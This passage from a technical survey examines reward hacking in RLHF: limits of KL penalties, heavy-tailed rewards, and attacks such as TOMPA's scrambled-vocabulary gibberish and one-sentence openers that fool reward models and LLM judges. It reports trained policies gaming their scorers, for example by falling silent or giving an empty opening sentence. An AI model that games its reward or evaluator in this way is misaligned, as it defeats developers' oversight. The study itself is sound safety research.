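$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 1.84 nats for $n = 16$ and 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$. Researchers long treated this expression as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ becomes. The expression is accurate when every response is so improbable that the same one is unlikely to appear twice among the $n$ samples, which is common for long texts.

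In the three-response example, best-of-16 returns the padded answer unless all 16 samples are ordinary, which happens 18.5% of the time. The padded answer's share therefore rises from 10% to 81.5%. The true KL divergence is 1.42 nats, somewhat below the bound.

Best-of-$n$ multiplies a response's probability by at most $n$, because the response has to appear among the samples. With $n = 16$, a gibberish response that had probability $10^{-40}$ therefore stays below $16 \times 10^{-40}$, whatever its reward. A trained attacker has no such limit, so the two methods may have the same KL divergence and still find different exploits.

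### When the reward has heavy tails

In the example, any $\beta$ above about 0.5 keeps the gibberish negligible. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that no value of $\beta$ is safe if the rewards of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows, for example as $1/t^3$.

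The construction takes all responses with rewards above some high threshold $t$ and raises their combined probability to $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average reward. Suppose $c = 10$ and the original probability of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$. At $t = 1{,}000$, the construction raises this probability from $10^{-9}$ to 1%, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it raises the probability from $10^{-18}$ to 0.001%, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. The same 10-point gain therefore requires less divergence as the threshold rises. If the original probability is $e^{-t}$ instead, the gain requires about 10 nats at any large threshold.

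A policy can thus have an arbitrarily high reward and almost no divergence from the reference policy. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy is no better than the reference policy in the limit. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the closed-form solution, $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so the objective has no optimum.

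They also show that the optimal policy's quality rises without limit as $\beta$ shrinks if the reward is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both are light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. When both are normally distributed, for example, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ splits into one factor for quality and another for error, so the optimal policy raises quality exactly as it would if there were no error. If quality also has a variance of 1, its average rises by $1/\beta$.

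The weakest assumption is independence, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge real reward models seem to violate. Suppose that quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model makes large, symmetrical errors on middling responses (those within one standard deviation of the average) but scores all others perfectly. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet nearly all extremely high scores belong to overrated middling responses, so the average quality of the top-scoring responses cannot settle more than one standard deviation above the mean. Kwa and colleagues suggest that some kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall even though the reward models tested so far look light-tailed.

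Their tests covered two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except that the results for Starling on random tokens were ambiguous.

They then searched for high-scoring strings with a faster relative of Greedy Coordinate Gradient. The best had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward and add 13.35 nats of KL divergence. The gain would exceed the KL penalty only if $\beta$ were below about 0.0014. A stronger search might have found better strings, and reward models have changed since, so this is limited evidence that KL penalties stop policies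 from writing gibberish.

The theorem concerns which policies exist, so the sampling problem described earlier still applies. To exploit the tail in the example above, an attacker that relies on sampling must first draw a response that occurs once in a billion samples. Heavy tails are most dangerous when similar but less extreme responses lead the attacker towards the extreme ones, or when a search can reach the extreme ones without sampling.

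Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence. For an order $\alpha$ greater than 1, this is

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

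KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio, so a few enormous ratios can dominate the Rényi divergence. With $\alpha = 2$, the two shifts of probability in the heavy-tailed example have Rényi divergences of 11.5 and 18.4 nats, compared with KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.0003. Zhang, Li and colleagues proved that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence limits the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, though not for tails as heavy as $1/t^3$. For the same class, they showed that best-of-$n$ rewards grow only as a power of $\log n$.

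To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy for up to 1,500 GRPO steps. They made the rewards artificially heavy-tailed by raising them to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping their signs, and used a stronger reward model as the gold reward. The gold reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter attacker against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. With a KL penalty, a separate reward model's scores rose and then fell while the attacked model's scores kept rising. With Rényi penalties, the separate model's scores levelled off. But they set $\beta$ to 1 for every penalty, and a policy's Rényi divergence is never smaller than its KL divergence. The Rényi runs were therefore more strictly constrained, and a larger $\beta$ might have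 given the KL runs some of the same benefit.

Another complication in the attacker experiment is that the reward model received the attacker's token numbers directly, without the prompt, although the two models have different vocabularies. The KL penalty kept the attacker's own text probable, but the same token numbers did not necessarily represent that text in the reward model's vocabulary. The result shows how a reward model's weaknesses can affect a KL-regularised attacker, but it is a poor guide to what ordinary training would find.

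### When the reference policy is an imitator

A reference policy is usually derived from a language model trained to imitate human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the people it imitates. Training makes human behaviour probable under the imitator, but does not make everything humans avoid improbable. If humans never do something and the imitator does it 1% of the time, a policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the humans.

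Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how humans behave and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis that has predicted human behaviour well so far.
2. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, then switches to pursuing high reward.
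3. The variant needs only a little more code, to describe the event and the reward. If it needs 30 extra bits, its prior weight is about a billionth ($2^{-30}$) of the original's.
4. Past data cannot lower that ratio, because both hypotheses have made identical predictions.
5. A policy that switches to pursuing reward after the event therefore has a divergence of at most about 30 bits, or 21 nats, from the imitator.

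The bound does not depend on how long the policy acts after the switch. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

The theorem assumes an imitator that no one can build and an agent capable enough to find the high-reward policy. Cohen and colleagues tested a weaker version of the idea with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a teacher, and the unmodified base model played a student. The teacher's reward was the positivity of the student's replies over a 256-token transcript, as rated by a small sentiment model. The teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode.

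An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student soon fell silent too. The first few silent turns used much of the budget. After that, the base model predicted more silence from the pattern of the conversation, so each further silent turn added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

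A policy with a total divergence of 10 nats can routinely produce a pattern that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 episodes. Longer episodes with the same total divergence budget had at least as large a share of silent turns, although their divergence per token was lower. Developers who monitor divergence per token could therefore overlook such an exploit, just as average perplexity can hide a few improbable tokens.

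Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It would give each action the lowest probability that any well-supported hypothesis gives it. With the remaining probability, it would ask a human for help. Under their assumptions, a policy close to this imitator is at least as close to the humans. They do not know how to build a practical version.

The argument is a more serious objection to KL penalties as a safety measure than to KL-regularised attackers as predictors. If the planned policy starts from the same imitator, it can make the same switch to silence with only a small KL divergence, so the exploit the attacker finds is a valid one. A filter based on how humans write would wrongly discard it.

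### Which divergence to penalise

Other divergence measures treat rare responses very differently. In the three-response example, one policy might write the gibberish 1% of the time, and another might always write the padded answer.

| Measure | 1% gibberish | Always padded |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the reference policy | 0.87 | 2.3 |
| KL with the two policies reversed | 0.01 | infinite |
| Total variation distance | 0.01 | 0.9 |
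| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 83 | 2.3 |
| Chi-squared divergence | $10^{36}$ | 9 |

Reversing the two policies in the KL formula gives a measure that penalises dropping the reference policy's usual responses but hardly penalises adding strange ones. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) therefore finds this measure vulnerable to excessive rewards. Total variation distance, which adds up the probability a policy has moved, has a similar weakness. Cohen and colleagues proved that if developers limit only this distance, the optimal policy raises the probability of reward-maximising actions and no others, even when the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

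The case for chi-squared divergence comes from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*. They assume that the reward model's scores and the gold reward have a correlation of $r$ on the reference policy's outputs. If $g$ is a policy's improvement in score over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations, its improvement in gold reward is at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

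standard deviations, where $\chi^2$ is the average probability ratio minus 1, taken over the trained policy's outputs. With a correlation of 0.8 and a gain of 1, a divergence of 1 guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.5. A divergence of 4 gives a lower bound of −0.25, which guarantees nothing. KL divergence rises only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it allows far larger ratios on rare outputs.

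The guarantee depends on knowing the correlation, which is uninformative about outputs that the reference policy almost never writes. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on language models, using a large reward model as the gold reward and a smaller one as the training signal. The reference policy scored 16.37 on the gold reward, and training with no penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94, with standard deviations of 0.27 and 0.07 across five runs. Both penalties prevented this drop, and the difference between them was small.

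They found a larger effect from whether the penalty compared individual actions or the states and actions reached over time. In tasks with many steps, small changes in each action can lead to situations the reference policy never encounters. In one simulated task, policies gave insulin to a diabetic patient and were trained on a reward that emphasised the cost of insulin. Policies that stayed close to the reference policy in each dose could still let glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. Penalising divergence in the states and actions reached over time worked much better. The two penalties are equivalent for a single response to a prompt, but they may not be for an AI agent that uses tools over many turns.

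Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that this method gives only a weak guarantee against the worst gold reward consistent with the correlation. They derive an objective that maximises the outcome in that worst case. It leads to the bound

$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

In the example above, this raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.5 to 0.8 when the divergence is 1, but barely changes it when the divergence is 4. Their policies did better in the worst case across several simulated tasks and a language-model task. They also found that Laidlaw and colleagues' policies still visited situations the reference policy never reached, partly because the network that estimated the divergence had too little training. The worst-case reward in such situations can be arbitrarily low, because the correlation places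 no limit on it.

A developer who wants the best policy has reason to consider these alternatives, but an attacker meant to predict a training run should use the same penalty as the run. If the run uses a KL penalty, an attacker with a chi-squared penalty will miss some exploits that the run can reach.

### Matching the attacker to the planned run

Matching $\beta$ means matching it relative to the scale of the reward. If a developer doubles every reward, $\beta$ must also double to leave the optimum unchanged. GRPO changes the scale too, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. If that standard deviation is 0.1 and the KL penalty is a separate term, a nominal $\beta$ of 0.04 acts like 0.004 on the original scale.

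Implementation matters too, since training code estimates the KL term from samples and may clip it, as *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out. If the code caps each token's log-ratio at 5, a token that the reference policy gives a probability of one in 10 billion adds 5 nats to the KL estimate instead of 23.

An attacker with too large a $\beta$ can miss exploits that the training run could easily reach. Suppose an exploit has a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 and a reward of 3, and nearly all other responses are ordinary and have a reward of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal attacker produces the exploit about once in 1,350 responses, so a developer might never notice it. With $\beta = 0.2$, the attacker produces the exploit 69% of the time. Too small a $\beta$ fills the list of exploits with patterns that the run's own penalty would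 suppress.

A penalty also behaves differently from a fixed budget. Cohen and colleagues first tried a constant penalty per token, but the agent either ignored it after discovering a high-reward strategy or, with a stronger penalty, never learned anything, so they switched to a budget. An attacker with a budget of 10 nats may therefore poorly predict what happens in a run whose penalty lets the policy drift much further.

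The starting model affects both the optimum and the chance of reaching it. Suppose a pattern has a probability of 1 in 1,000 in the attacker's starting model and 1 in a million in the policy. If the attacker started from the policy instead, the pattern would need about $6.9\beta$ more reward to offset its lower starting probability. The difference in sampling is often more important. Over 76,800 responses, the attacker's starting model would produce the pattern about 77 times, whereas the policy would probably not produce it at all. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) follows the same principle in searching for prompts that make a model write unsafe text, and scores each prompt's likelihood under the model it attacks.

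The number of training steps can have a similar effect to $\beta$. Suppose each step of an idealised run without a KL penalty multiplies every response's probability by $e^{0.02r}$ and rescales. After 50 steps the policy is the optimum for $\beta = 1$, and after 125 steps it is the optimum for $\beta = 0.4$. Stopping early therefore acts like a KL penalty, and an attacker trained for half as many steps as the policy behaves as if its $\beta$ were twice as large. Real runs are less regular because they depend on samples. The time an exploit takes to emerge also depends on how often the policy produces it and the reward model accepts it.

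In long GRPO runs on mathematics, *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a relatively large KL penalty coefficient ($\beta = 0.04$) delayed the collapse of training but lowered accuracy. A short attacker run with that setting could look healthy because it ends before a problem appears.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the variety of a policy's outputs keeps falling when training has no KL penalty, whereas a penalty holds the policy near its starting point. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a simplified model of training with an unreliable verifier. Without a penalty, the share of bad answers goes to either 0 or 1, depending on the verifier's errors. With any positive penalty coefficient $\beta$, it settles in between, though possibly very close to 1 if $\beta$ is tiny. An attacker with a KL penalty could therefore make an exploit look rare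 when a planned run without one would end up producing nothing else.

The closed-form optimum doesn't predict what runs without a KL penalty reach. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it puts all its probability on the highest-scoring string, which in the three-response example is the gibberish that training would never sample. What an unpenalised run reaches depends on its starting model, samples, learning rate and length. To predict it, a developer has to train the attacker without a penalty under the same conditions, which takes about as much compute as the run itself. Using a smaller model or fewer steps saves compute but brings back some of the mismatch.

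## What searches find when fluency is not required

Some researchers have searched for reward model exploits without restricting the language of the outputs. They found gibberish that leading reward models score above careful answers. They also found preferences, such as one for evasive answers, that a policy could exploit in ordinary English. None of these researchers trained an ordinary policy against the same reward models, so their results don't show which of these weaknesses a policy would learn to exploit in training.

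### An attacker with a scrambled vocabulary

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning normally starts from natural language, because that is what a language model writes. Zhang, Huo and colleagues got round this with TOMPA (Token Mapping Perturbation Attack), which puts a fixed substitution table between the attacker and the reward model. Each training step runs as follows:

1. The attacker, an ordinary chat model, writes eight responses to each of 64 prompts.
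2. The table replaces every token with a token from the reward model's vocabulary, which turns the responses into gibberish.
3. The reward model scores the gibberish as an answer to the original prompt.
4. GRPO, with no KL penalty, makes the attacker more likely to write the responses whose scrambled versions scored well.

Because the table never changes, the attacker can learn which of its words turn into tokens that the reward model scores highly. Zhang, Huo and colleagues tried two tables. One keeps each token's number but looks it up in a different model's vocabulary. The other shuffles a vocabulary that the attacker and the reward model share.

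Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. They also attacked a version built on Qwen3-8B. They trained on 10,000 prompts from real users and tested on 100 others, again with eight responses each. A response counted as a success if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Response | Llama: mean reward | Llama: success | Qwen: mean reward | Qwen: success |
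|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answer | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Attacker, other model's vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attacker, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One test prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The shuffled attacker's text repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. The Llama reward model scored this text at 43.75 and GPT-5's story at 30.63, so the text can be called an exploit without human grading.

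The random strings rule out the simplest explanation, that the reward model gives high scores to anything unfamiliar. None of the 800 strings beat GPT-5 on the Llama model, which suggests that fewer than about 0.4% of random strings would. The few successes on the Qwen model probably came from prompts where GPT-5's answer scored very badly, since even the best of eight random strings averaged only −6.87. Tiwari and colleagues saw a similar contrast between random and optimised tokens in a model that scores the steps of mathematical solutions.

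Scrambling alone does not produce the high scores either. Before training, the shuffled attacker's responses averaged −18.15 on the Llama model, well below random tokens, and about 1% of them succeeded. During training, the average rose past GPT-5's. Less extreme gibberish already earned some extra reward, as in the earlier example of exclamation marks added one at a time, so the attacker did not have to find a finished exploit by chance. An ordinary learning rate and batches of 512 responses were enough once the attacker started from gibberish.

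### The jump near 2,048 tokens

Zhang, Huo and colleagues also truncated the attacker's responses at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the results, for the attack on the Llama model that used another model's vocabulary. The shortest responses had negative scores. Longer ones had modest positive scores, but the average stayed below GPT-5's 17.48 at every length up to 1,792 tokens. It then jumped from about 7 at 1,792 tokens to more than 30 at 2,048.

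The limit on response length during training was also 2,048 tokens. Training rewarded the attacker only for its complete response, so the opening did not need to score well by itself. The jump may occur because the reward model responds to a long enough stretch of the pattern, or because the last 256 tokens contain most of the exploit. Scoring those last tokens alone would help distinguish the two explanations.

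In either case, a search limited to short strings would miss this exploit, and a training run that capped responses at 1,000 tokens could not produce it in this form. But the KL-penalised attack by Zhang, Li and colleagues still raised the Llama model's scores with responses of at most 512 tokens. High scores were also more common than a normal distribution would predict.

The separate reward model's scores rose at first, so such weaknesses may not be unique to one reward model. If the remapped text was gibberish throughout, both models overrated some of the same patterns for a while, and the separate model was a doubtful substitute for the gold reward.

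### Scoring every one-word answer

Reinforcement learning can miss exploits because it explores only some of the possible outputs. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively by limiting answers to one token. They used ten open reward models, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 256,000 candidates for reward models built on Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Llama.

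Although the search ignored likelihood, most of the top answers were ordinary words. A small Gemma-based model ranked "LOVE" first, followed closely by "felicity" and the obscure coinage "sonder". A Llama-based model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. The main exception was another Llama-based model, which ranked an end-of-text marker second and had three code fragments, such as ".Nullable", in its top 20.

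The results differ from TOMPA's partly because the search spaces differ in size. A response of 2,048 tokens can take more than $10^{10{,}000}$ forms, which leaves far more room for strange exceptions than the 256,000 possible one-token answers do. Many of the best one-token answers would also have passed a likelihood filter. "Love", "Hope", "Joy" and "Wonder" were among the most probable answers of the instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters.

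"Love" is a reasonable answer, so a high score for it is not an exploit. Christian, Kirk and colleagues looked for where the reward models disagreed with people, using 1.8 million choices that 12,515 visitors to a website had made between pairs of things, people and concepts. They had the reward models rank the same items, about 7,500 in all. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the models' average agreement was 0.29 with the visitors and 0.55 with one another.

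One of the largest gaps was for "Black people", which the visitors ranked about 200th and the models ranked 6,591st on average. Christian, Kirk and colleagues suggest that such groups appear mostly in the rejected examples of training data meant to discourage harmful responses. The visitors were not a representative sample, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. This error gives good answers too little reward, rather than rewarding bad ones too much as an exploit does. But training depends only on differences in reward, so a policy could still gain by leaving these groups out of its answers, even in fluent text.

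When the researchers also asked for the worst thing ever, a few answers, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both questions. These evasive answers come closer to an exploit because a policy can easily give them, and training might make them more common whatever the question.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. This tendency was statistically significant in all ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing, in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". After the researchers allowed for how positive or negative each word was, the counts became two, five and eight. A reference policy also tends to give common words a higher probability, so a KL penalty would do little to counter this bias and might reinforce it. Christian, Kirk and colleagues leave open how the bias and the penalty interact during training.

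They then searched for longer answers with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, using the small Gemma-based model. The string `**LIFE.` scored 9.4, about twice as high as the best single token. A longer answer about the worst thing ever ended with "This famous response WINS!" The strings are garbled, but they suggest features that a developer could test in fluent text, such as bold formatting and praise for the answer.

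### Preferences inherited from pretraining

Some of these preferences come from the language model that a reward model is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the same ten reward models with 54 versions of the question. They compared words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", with words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". When asked for something good, Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher. The pattern reversed when the models were asked for something bad.

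The underlying language models differed in the same way, both before and after instruction tuning. To find their largest differences, the researchers rearranged the formula for the KL-regularised optimum. If training turns a model with probabilities $p$ into one with probabilities $q$, then $\log q - \log p$ is proportional, up to an additive constant, to the reward that would have caused the change. They could therefore treat the difference between two models' log probabilities as a reward and score every token with it.

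The raw scores had the usual problem of an unrestricted search: they could be very large for junk tokens that neither model would ever write. Suppose that $p$ is $10^{-12}$ and $q$ is $10^{-9}$ for a junk token, while a real answer goes from 10% to 40%. The junk token's raw score is 6.9 and the real answer's is 1.4. Christian, Thompson and colleagues multiplied the raw score by the token's average probability under the two models:

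$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The real answer now scores 0.35 and the junk token scores about $3 \times 10^{-9}$. With this formula, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Gemma and Llama models of different sizes. A high score meant that the Llama model favoured the word.

The researchers checked the method on a change they had made themselves, so the check is also a small test of likelihood restrictions in general. They fine-tuned Gemma to answer with one of ten words, including "authority" and "obedience", and compared it with the original model. Raw scores did not rank all ten words at the top. Neither did scores weighted by the original model's probabilities, because the original model rarely gave those answers. Weighting by the tuned model's probabilities, or by the average of the two models' probabilities, put all ten at the top.

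A filter based on the starting policy can fail in the same way. The comparison is limited because the experiment used supervised fine-tuning on chosen words, and because a developer who searches before training does not yet have the trained policy's probabilities. Still, weighting by the starting model's likelihoods did not help in that experiment, although another likelihood weighting did.

The inherited preferences can persist through much of reward-model training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues trained reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 human comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Largely removing the gap took about 100,000 comparisons or more. A reward model built on Qwen, which favoured relationship words even more than the Gemma one, still differed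 from both after that much training.

Restricting the search to likely outputs would still find a preference of this kind. If the policy and the reward model both come from Gemma, the policy already tends to write the words that the reward model favours. The bias could then grow during training without producing unusual-looking text. It is less clear whether the bias counts as an exploit, because "love" is not a worse answer than "freedom". The researchers expect the highest-scoring words to influence the policies that developers train, but they did not train a policy with these reward models.

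### Whether a policy could get there

The case for ignoring gibberish is strongest when training has a KL penalty. In the example from Kwa and colleagues, a policy that occasionally wrote an adversarial string gained almost no reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. With the same divergence, a policy could gain far more reward by writing only the best one in 630,000 of its usual responses.

TOMPA's strings offer a larger gain, but they are much longer. Suppose one has 2,048 tokens with an average negative log-likelihood of 5 under the policy. Always producing this string would add about 10,000 nats of divergence. A gain of 26 points over a GPT-5 answer would justify this only if $\beta$ were below about 0.0026. The strings are repetitive, so the true divergence could be lower.

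Even without a KL penalty, the policy has to reach the string by small steps. If its ordinary answers score about as well as GPT-5's, many of those steps would lower its reward, and training would push it back towards ordinary text. Random tokens score −3.42 on the Llama model, and even a mostly complete TOMPA string scores less than a good answer. TOMPA's attacker avoided this problem because the substitution table turned its first responses into gibberish with low scores.

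However, a policy might still reach gibberish gradually, by adding a few odd tokens to the end of a good answer and then adding more if the score rose. TOMPA tested only responses that were gibberish from start to finish, so its results neither support nor rule out this route. Some routes to unreadable text do exist, since training without a strong penalty has sometimes produced it, as with the GPT-2 sentiment policy.

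The weaknesses also matter when the reward model scores text that the developer's policy didn't write. Developers may use the same reward model to filter training data or to choose between responses from several models. Someone who wants a high score could then submit a TOMPA string directly, even if the policy would be very unlikely to produce it. The attack needs only the reward model's scores, not its parameters. Zhang, Huo and colleagues suggest adding such strings to the reward model's training data. A perplexity filter might take less work, although the repetition in many of the strings would lower their perplexity.

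For a developer planning one short run with a KL penalty, fixing the reward model's handling of TOMPA's strings is probably a low priority. The evasive answers and the low scores for identity groups deserve more attention, because a policy can exploit both in ordinary English. The developer can check for both with paired rewrites and a count of the policy's own responses.

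## Attacks compared with training on the same reward model

A few research groups have attacked a reward model and also trained a policy on it. The attacks and the training runs mostly found different exploits, but when the groups added the attacks' findings to the reward model's training data, later policies still took longer to go wrong. Such an improvement is therefore weak evidence that an attack found the exploits that policy training would have reached.

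### Two models that score mathematical steps

Tiwari and colleagues studied process reward models, which score every step of a solution. Their Skywork models estimate the probability that the solution will succeed, and the reward is the estimate at the last step. Their Qwen model is meant to find the first mistake, so the reward is the lowest score of any step.

The attack began with flawed solutions to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. It added up to 100 tokens to each solution and used gradients to choose the tokens that raised the score most. The search started with weighted mixtures of tokens and gradually forced each mixture towards a single one. It had no fluency term. Tiwari and colleagues optimised one set of tokens on eight solutions from the 2024 examination, then added the same tokens to eight solutions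 from 2025. These are the average scores for the 2025 solutions:

| Reward model | No added tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.320 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.287 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

Only the first row shows a clear effect. Averages over eight solutions vary a lot, so the changes of a few hundredths in the other two rows are weak evidence of an effect. Without any added tokens, for example, the Qwen model gave the 2024 solutions an average score of 0.658 and the 2025 solutions 0.287.

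The tokens that exploited the small Skywork model were mostly connectors and formatting, such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Scores also stayed high when Tiwari and colleagues altered the sequence slightly, so a policy in training would not have to find one exact string.

They then used GRPO to train a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the 2024 problems. With the small Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the policy never solved more than 3–4% of the problems. Low accuracy alone is weak evidence of an exploit because AIME problems are very hard for a policy of this size, but a large rise in reward without a matching rise in accuracy does indicate one.

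To see what had earned the extra reward, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy, so rewording removed 43% of the gain. The other 57% was not real progress either, since the policy still solved almost none of the problems. The paper describes the policy's solutions as elaborate but flawed.

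This did not show up in an earlier test with fluent text, in which GPT-4o reworded ordinary solutions from an existing benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's scores fell by only 0.02 on average. One possible reason is that ordinary solutions contain very little of the wording that training moves a policy towards. From that test alone, a developer could easily have concluded that wording made no difference. The comparison is imperfect because the training run used the smaller Skywork model.

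The token attack better predicted the results of training here. It easily fooled the small Skywork model, and both the attack and the policy raised their scores with text that looks like mathematical argument. The match is loose, though, because Tiwari and colleagues don't report how often words such as "Therefore" appear in the trained policy's solutions, and the policy may have been using a different exploit of the same general kind. They also did not train a policy on the larger Skywork model, which would have tested whether its resistance to the token attack carried over to training.

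### The empty sentence

On the Qwen model, the token attack failed but training produced an exploit. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy dropped to zero, because the policy had learned to answer with a single sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so a reward model that penalizes mistakes gives it the maximum score.

The form of the search explains the attack's miss better than its unreadable tokens do. The attack could only add tokens to an existing solution, and the reward is the lowest step score. If the four steps of a flawed solution score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7, the reward is 0.2, and adding a step that scores 1.0 doesn't change it. Because the attack placed its tokens before the solution, they could affect how the reward model scored the later steps, but the attack couldn't remove the flawed step, as the policy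 could.

A perplexity penalty on the added tokens would not have changed this. A search over whole responses, with or without a fluency restriction, would have found the exploit if it had included a very short response.

The search also performed poorly within its own constraints. With 100 tokens, it lowered the average score of the eight solutions it was optimising from 0.658 to 0.437. Harmless filler might well have lowered the score less, so a failed attack of this kind is poor evidence that a reward model is robust.

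Training may have reached the empty sentence gradually, though Tiwari and colleagues do not trace the path. Suppose the Qwen model marks each step as wrong with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. A solution with ten steps then has no step marked wrong 11% of the time, one with five steps 33% of the time, and one with a single step 80% of the time. Because the score is based on the worst step, each step the policy dropped would raise its expected reward, so it could have shortened its answers little by little until only the opening was left.

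One of their simpler tests looks informative in hindsight. When they deleted the question and kept the solution unchanged, the Qwen reward model's score fell by only 0.07 on average. A reward model whose score hardly depends on the question may also reward an answer unrelated to it.

Training against a very different scorer produced almost the same exploit. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which compared each response with a reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openers such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted that sentence as a correct answer to 90.8% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, and accepted a lone colon just as often.

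Zhao and colleagues began their search with the openers that the policy had found during training, and looked for phrases with similar embeddings. One of these, "mental process", fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of the GSM8K problems. A developer can test a list of such openers on a new judge in a few minutes, without any optimisation, and the collapse of two training runs suggests that this check is worth doing.

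### An attacker that looks for disagreement

Bukharin and colleagues trained their attacker by reinforcement learning, so it could write whole responses. Their method, Adv-RM, needs two reward models: the target $r_1$ and a second model $r_2$. For each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the attacker receives

$$r_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

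The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the starting model's responses to that prompt. The constant $C$ is meant to keep the value in the second case always below the value in the first. Both reward models' scores are scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weight $\lambda$ was 8, 10 or 12.

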